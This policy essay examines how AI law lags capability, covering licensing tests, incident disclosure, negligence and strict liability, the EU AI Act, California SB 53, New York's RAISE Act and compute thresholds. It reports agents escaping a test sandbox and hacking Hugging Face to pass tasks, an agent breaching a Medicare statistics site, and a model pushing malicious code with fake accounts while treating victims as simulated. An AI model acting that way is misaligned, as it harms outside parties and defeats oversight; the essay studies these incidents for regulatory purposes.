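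A more general reply, much of which Yampolskiy himself collects, is that we can predict some things about a system without predicting its every action. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have said what move it would make next, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yudkowsky described this as a balance between "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom, who expects competing superintelligences to behave partly as economic theory would predict, and Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures.

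This helps the law to some extent, because judges and regulators mostly care about outcomes. An inspector does not need to know each step an AI system will take in running a water supply if she can be confident that the water will stay clean. But the chess programmers knew their machine's goal, and the rules of chess limited it to moves that could not hurt a bystander. An AI agent (a system that takes actions for itself, such as running programs or using websites) has far more options. It may reach exactly the outcome its makers predicted but cause harm through the steps it takes to get there.

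### Licensing and the tests of July 2026

A licence is useful only if the tests behind it are informative. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The chance that it behaves well in all $n$ independent test runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, an office therefore needs about three thousand incident-free runs. For a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million, and a system used a billion times could still misbehave about a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

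In July 2026, the testing itself caused harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring the hacking ability of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. They were largely looking for ways to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An investigation by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had earlier believed that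 one or two agents were involved.

OpenAI could have predicted the agents' aim, which it had set, but it did not foresee how they would pursue it, despite some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that even after the break-in, the company at first saw mainly a security failure, and only later understood that the models had turned to unwanted strategies because their tasks were hard.

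A licence required only when a company releases a model would not have prevented this incident, because the harm came during testing and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. Arbel and colleagues had already argued that regulation of AI should begin during research and development, and the incident is good evidence for their view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, and that outside evaluators should assess how companies train models as well as the finished products.

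The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times across several models, with some safety filters switched off and with access to the internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

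The test succeeded as a measurement. At a rate of nine in 43, even ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of exposing the behaviour. But the model was tested without its usual protections, so the figure does not show how often the public would encounter the same behaviour.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an analysis based on simulated versions of the test. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A licensing office therefore cannot rely on interviewing a model, because the model may correctly answer that an action is harmful and take it anyway.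 The researchers also advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation. If a licensing office followed this advice, an applicant could not dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model thought the situation was simulated.

Good results are harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the test. Better training would make the public safer, but if the models detected the test, the results reveal little about how they would behave outside it. An office can reasonably refuse a licence because of a bad result, but a good result is weaker grounds for granting one until the office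 can tell these explanations apart.

AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in cybersecurity tests. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That is hard to dispute after July, but the more tightly a laboratory seals a test, the less the test resembles the world the model will work in, and the easier it may be for the model to tell the two apart.

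### Disclosure and the Medicare breach

A disclosure law relies less on prediction because it requires a company to report what has already happened, but the company still has to know about it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no sign that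 the agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

The email came after a delay of 83 days. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. A statutory duty to report incidents promptly could have removed most of the second delay, but it would not have shortened the first. Faster reporting by the company also would not have made the Australian government pass the news along any faster.

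OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. An office that looked for break-ins only during hacking tests could have missed this behaviour. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the office might have learned little about the agent by testing a public version.

Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can overlook such an event even when it is searching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and published them in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If a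 law had required Anthropic to disclose every incident it knew of in July, the company could have complied fully and still left out the fourth. To be useful, a disclosure law would probably have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to search them.

### A warehouse of spoiled food

When testing and disclosure fail to prevent harm, the injured person can still sue. The usual claim is negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

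Suppose an AI company asks an internal agent to collect data on electricity prices. The agent learns that a cold-storage firm publishes some figures about its power use, and breaks into the firm's computers to get the rest. It accidentally shuts off the freezers, and $2 million worth of food spoils. The agent had behaved well in every test, but the company had tested it only offline.

The outcome of a negligence case can depend heavily on how broadly the judge describes the harm. Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact course of events, so the firm bringing the claim need not show that anyone expected an agent studying electricity prices to cause a warehouse to defrost. It may be enough that the company being sued should have foreseen its agent breaking into somebody's computers. Before 2026, the company could have argued that such a break-in was far-fetched.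 That argument would be much harder to make now, since OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world.

The firm must also prove a lack of reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

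Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost the company $30,000 to keep the agent off the internet and give it stored data instead. If the best estimate anyone could have made beforehand put the chance of such a break-in at one in a thousand, the expected loss was $2,000 and the company was entitled to leave the connection on. Suppose the true chance was in fact one in twenty, so that the expected loss was $100,000 and the precaution was well worth taking. Because nobody knew that, the firm loses its case and pays for the food itself.

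A company can also benefit under negligence law from not knowing the risk. If the company had run better tests and discovered the true odds, it would have had to spend the $30,000 or accept liability. Because it did not run them, it can plead that it had no way of knowing. A judge might answer that a reasonable company would have tested the agent with a connection, but the two sides would then argue over how much testing was reasonable for a new kind of system.

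Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. The cold-storage firm would have to prove that the agent caused the loss and that the rule covers this kind of activity. The company would then owe it $2 million, and nobody would have to decide what the company could have predicted. The company would also have a reason to find out the true odds, because spending $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000 saves it money. It might decide that the job was not worth giving to an agent.

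Strict liability still requires the victim to know whom to sue. The cold-storage firm might see only that somebody had broken in, while the records that identified the agent were on the AI company's computers. In the Medicare case, the agency apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. A company that expects to pay for every harm it admits to has a reason to keep quiet about those harms, so strict liability works better alongside a duty to disclose. Strict liability can also discourage useful work, since a developer would pay for all the harm its systems did while other people enjoyed much of the benefit.

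### Insurance

Liability of any kind deters only those who could pay. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee, whom Yampolskiy quotes, worried that people who use unpredictable algorithms would impose costs on others without being able to compensate them. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and a legislature could likewise require it of companies that run powerful agents.

Car insurers set premiums by using past claims to estimate how many drivers will crash, without needing to predict which ones. If insurers could make similar estimates for AI, their premiums would put a price on risk before any harm occurred, and they could require tests or inspections as a condition of cover.

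However, AI agents have a short record, and each new generation of models makes that record less relevant. During an intelligence explosion, last year's claims might concern systems as outdated as those of a decade ago are today. Losses from AI may also occur at the same time. Drivers usually make mistakes independently, but thousands of copies of a model share the same faults, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents also influenced one another. An insurer would probably charge high premiums, exclude the worst cases or limit what it would pay, and some harms would be too large for any insurer or defendant to cover.

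### Agents without intentions

Many laws depend on what a person intended or knew. Hacking is usually a crime only if someone meant to gain access without permission, and an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) feared that people could escape such laws by giving the work to an AI program, which in their view has no intentions.

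They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, as it does of someone who manages another person's money, the stricter standard would remain. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

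Ayres and Balkin would treat people and programs differently because, they argue, a lenient standard protects human freedom. If a court could punish every honest mistake, people would be afraid to speak. A program has no such freedom to lose. They compare a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person to a badly designed product. Its makers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as new problems appear. They would also have to warn users, though a warning would not excuse a poor design.

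This approach helps with opacity because a court does not have to work out what went on inside the model. It helps less with surprise, because a court may still treat only foreseeable consequences as intended. If the cold-storage case were the first of its kind, the firm might find its claim as hard to win as under ordinary negligence. Later claimants would do better, because after July 2026 it would be hard to defend a company that did not watch for break-ins by agents doing ordinary research. But the standard becomes stricter only after an incident becomes known.

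*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would let courts go a little further. It cites experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and lists factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. People or companies would still be responsible, and the AI would not become a legal person.

Both proposals need a person or company to hold responsible. In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that there may sometimes be none. She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as Roman associations, Hindu idols and modern corporations have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person. There were candidates for responsibility in the incidents of 2026, including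 two in the British case: Anthropic, which had trained the model, and AISI, which had connected it to the internet. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a court would examine what each could reasonably have done. But if somebody had released an agent anonymously, or an agent had copied itself beyond its owner's control, the court would have no one to examine.

*Governing Hyperobjects* is much more pessimistic about regulation in general. It compares AI to global warming, which is too large and spread out for institutions to see whole, and argues that liability and other ordinary tools fail because they assume clear causes and stable, identifiable actors. But it also accepts that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate. Lawsuits are nearly always about a particular system and a particular loss, so most of liability law still applies. The argument is stronger for harms that no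 single system causes, such as the combined effect of millions of agents on a market, where a claimant could prove the loss but not show whose agent was responsible.

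## 2021 to 2026: the first AI laws and how far they lagged

Since 2021, several governments have written AI laws, and their dates show how quickly legislators can work. The European Union started first and has taken longest. California's law took effect less than six months after its author expanded the bill to cover frontier models, but it did not apply to the first serious incident. The US federal government acted within weeks, but only by asking companies to cooperate.

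### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system met the requirements before selling it.

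ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because it has no single use. The same model can write a poem, rank job applications or help with a cyberattack. In 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough, but the final text gave "general-purpose" models a chapter of binding rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
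| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts a version with duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
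| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices |

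The Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers any company that puts one on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, depending on the harm. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

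The Act covers internal deployment much less thoroughly. Its duties for models generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and research before that point is largely exempt. Once the model is on the market, the company must also consider dangers that arise during development. But a company that kept its best model for its own researchers might have very few duties to the Commission. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident.

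Enforcement also began late. The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring the general-purpose duties during the first year they applied. By December 2026 it had held the power to fine for only four months. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk duties are the oldest part of the proposal and will be the last to apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that companies would not face the old deadline. The EU managed this with six days to spare. As well as postponing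 these duties, the Omnibus banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and gave the Commission's AI Office wider supervisory powers.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill's duties applied before a company used the model for anything beyond training and testing, so they covered internal deployment. The fine for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training.

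The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, although eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He found it too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). He also objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

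The replacement was SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a bill under that number in January 2025. On 9 July, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he turned it into a bill on frontier models, drawing on the experts' report. Newsom signed it 82 days later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. It adds duties for "large" ones, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than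 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 covers internal deployment, but lightly. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law does not limit how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one.

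The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about every eighteen minutes. The fines apply only to large developers. A company that trained an enormous model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would still have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for not reporting them. This gap could matter in an intelligence explosion, when a company might gain more by using its best model than by selling it.

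### The first test of SB 53

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a Californian company, and SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason is that the break-in injured nobody. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Another category requires harm on the catastrophic scale.

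The remaining category, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. A lawyer could argue that the July incident qualified, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception. But that argument would be hard to win, because the agents were mainly trying to pass the test and the link to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage is uncertain.

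In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition fits the recent hack so closely that it might not cover an agent that damaged a hospital's systems without exposing any data.

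SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and revise it as its models change, which is meant to keep the law from becoming outdated. The company has 30 days to publish and justify any important revision. The first dispute about this approach arose in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Its reports on three later releases contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which did not cover loss of control, and said it was confident that it complied with the law. If the Midas Project is right, the state doesn't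 need to prove that a model was dangerous, only that the company broke its own promise, which a court can determine fairly quickly even when the technology is new.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office announced that it had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. It sued OpenAI in November. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

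The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Those laws are decades older than any frontier model. The complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Even under a stricter version of SB 53, the 15-day reporting period would not have started until then.

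The state sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for an investigation of this size. The suit supports Bennett Moses's point that existing law can often cover new conduct. But the case has only begun, and the companies will release more models before a court decides it.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, and only because lawmakers had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

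The original Act covered companies based on how much they spent on computation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced this test with a revenue threshold of $500 million and lowered the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the changes brought the Act into line with SB 53, so the Act probably treats internal deployment similarly.

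New York's version sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so officials can fill in details without returning to the legislature.

Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But a transparency law still has to specify what companies must disclose, and the Hugging Face incident showed within seven months that California's specification was too narrow.

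### The executive order and the Accord

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result would make a system a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing and states that it does not create a licensing system. It does not require developers to report incidents, and the early access covers models due for release, so the government would not review a model that a company kept for its own use.

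Trump declined to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he feared it would stifle innovation. A version with a shorter period was ready less than two weeks later. A legislature could hardly have settled the question so fast, but the order was easier to agree on because it didn't require the companies to do anything.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, after the summer's incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It covers only the companies that signed, and Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. Amodei signed but called it only "a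 start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions future laws or regulations without saying what they might contain.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 all use a compute threshold to decide which models matter. For a typical language model, developers can estimate the computation used in training with a rule of thumb:

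$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

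Legislators have good reasons to use computation as a threshold, though it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. Training on this scale also costs so much that the threshold exempts universities and small companies. SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

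These thresholds become outdated in two opposite ways. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper and investment grows, so a law meant for a few leading companies may eventually cover many ordinary ones. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fell below California's threshold although US government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. The threshold therefore misses some risks, though a model that is easy to hijack is not necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe.

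The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model that fell below SB 53's threshold, and would have no duties under the law for it. Models can also become more capable by doing more computation each time they answer a question. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold, but not the computation used to answer questions.

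The laws differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the European threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass in another bill. The federal order lets officials set a threshold based on tested hacking ability and change it without any public procedure. This makes the federal threshold the quickest to change, but because it is classified, it is also the hardest for anyone outside the government to check.

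An annual review is reasonable when the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If algorithmic progress ran ten times as fast, that computation would halve about every 24 days, or about fifteen times between reviews.

### From months to doublings

A law's lag is better measured by how many times AI capability doubles before the law applies than by months alone. If the delay is $L$ months and capability doubles every $d$ months, capability doubles $L/d$ times and grows by a factor of $2^{L/d}$.

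METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the period since 2023. The table uses seven months as the slow case and four months as the fast one.

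| Period counted | Months | Doublings (slow case) | Doublings (fast case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its expansion into a frontier-model bill to application (July 2025 to January 2026) | 6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to application (March 2025 to January 2027) | 22 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's application (February 2024 to January 2026) | 23 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
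| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, from Parliament's version to application (June 2023 to August 2025) | 26 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| The same duties, until the Commission could impose fines (June 2023 to August 2026) | 38 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The European high-risk duties took the longest, with 79 months between the proposal in April 2021 and the new date in December 2027. Even at the slow rate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double about 11 times in that period, growing about 2,500-fold. The fast rate would be misleading here because it describes progress only since 2023.

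The result depends heavily on the starting date. SB 53 looks quick if the count starts in July 2025, when Wiener expanded the bill to cover frontier models, but much of the thinking had been done for SB 1047, and California had no frontier-model law in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that capability keeps doubling at a steady rate and that a law has no effect before it applies, although companies often prepare early. METR's measure mostly concerns software, and a task twice as long is not twice as dangerous. A law can also cover models far more capable than any its drafters knew. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, for example, does not depend on the models of 2025. The doublings therefore show how outdated the drafters' knowledge was when their law began to apply, which matters most for detailed definitions like the ones that excluded the Hugging Face incident.

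At an acceleration factor of ten, even California's six months would contain five years of progress at the earlier pace. That is nearly the 63 months the EU originally allowed between proposing its high-risk duties and applying them. The deadlines within the laws would also span more progress, with five months' worth in the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident and two and a half years' worth in the three months between summaries of internal risk.

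### Slow procedure or political choice

Of the 79 months of the European delay, the 39 from the proposal to the Act's entry into force went to negotiation. The Act then gave companies and governments 24 months to prepare for the high-risk duties, and the Omnibus added 16 months for stand-alone systems. Just over half of the delay therefore came after the Act entered into force.

Some of that time went into real work. A company can't easily show that its system is accurate enough until somebody has decided how to measure accuracy, and White & Case notes that many of the standards and guidelines are still under development. But the EU also chose to wait for them. It could have applied the duties on time and left regulators and courts to judge what was adequate, as courts do with "reasonable care", though companies would have faced more uncertainty.

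The Omnibus shows how fast the EU can act when most of those involved want the same thing. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June 2026. It was in force eight months after the Commission proposed it. The comparison makes the EU look a little faster than it is, because postponing a duty is easier than writing one and an approaching deadline pressed everyone to act.

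In the United States, political choice explains more of the lag than slow legislatures do. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months, but the governor took another six to sign it, and the amended law does not take effect until 2027. Both governors had reasons for their objections, and vague legal duties can do harm.

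Political choice also determined what the laws left out. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators, among other changes, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, withdrew risk assessments of internally used models from public view, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Without that last change, the law would have had a better chance of covering the Hugging Face incident. A faster legislature would not have closed this gap, because legislators had considered a wider definition and rejected it.

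There was also a respectable argument for caution. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report calls the law a first step and says California still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. The state will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, but the present definition of an incident does not require the summary to include the July attack.

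A crisis during an intelligence explosion would affect the two causes of delay differently. Fear can change a governor's mind overnight, and legislatures have passed emergency statutes in days, but training inspectors and finishing a technical standard take longer. A crisis also might not weaken the opposition to new laws, because a company close to an intelligence explosion would have more to lose from regulation than any company that lobbied against SB 53.

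## 2025 and 2026: how much time an explosion would leave

By December 2026, nobody had measured an acceleration factor close to ten. The best-documented estimate, which covers one company, was about two. That could be an early stage of a rise to ten, or a one-time gain that will level off. Which it is depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, and economists have a simple model for that.

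### The feedback model

Let $A$ be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful ability the company gets from a fixed set of chips. Let $E$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kE^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the percentage rate at which the software improves, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. While people do the research, companies hire more of them each year, and the extra effort roughly offsets the growing difficulty.

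If AI does the research, $E$ rises with $A$, because better software gives the company more or better researchers on the same chips. Replacing $E$ with $A$ makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If $\beta$ is larger, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gain in researchers. Progress then slows, so a company could automate its research completely without causing an intelligence explosion.

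In this model, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. That multiplier is 0.8 if $\lambda$ is 0.82 and $\beta$ is 0.50, and 1.25 if the two values are swapped. Suppose the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

| Doubling | Months, if each takes 0.8 times as long as the last | Months, if each takes 1.25 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
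| Second | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Third | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 14.6 |
| All five | 20.2 | 49.2 |

The software ends up 32 times better in both cases. In the accelerating case, this takes less time than New York needed to bring the RAISE Act from introduction to application, while in the slowing case it takes at least twice as long as the Act did.

The two cases look similar at first. After a year, the software has doubled about 2.3 times in one and 1.8 times in the other. A legislature that wanted proof of acceleration before it acted would need measurements precise enough to tell those numbers apart, and waiting for them would use up more than half of the twenty months.

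If the doublings kept accelerating in this pattern, infinitely many would fit into thirty months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Some limit would end the pattern before then, but the model does not show when.

### Estimates of the returns

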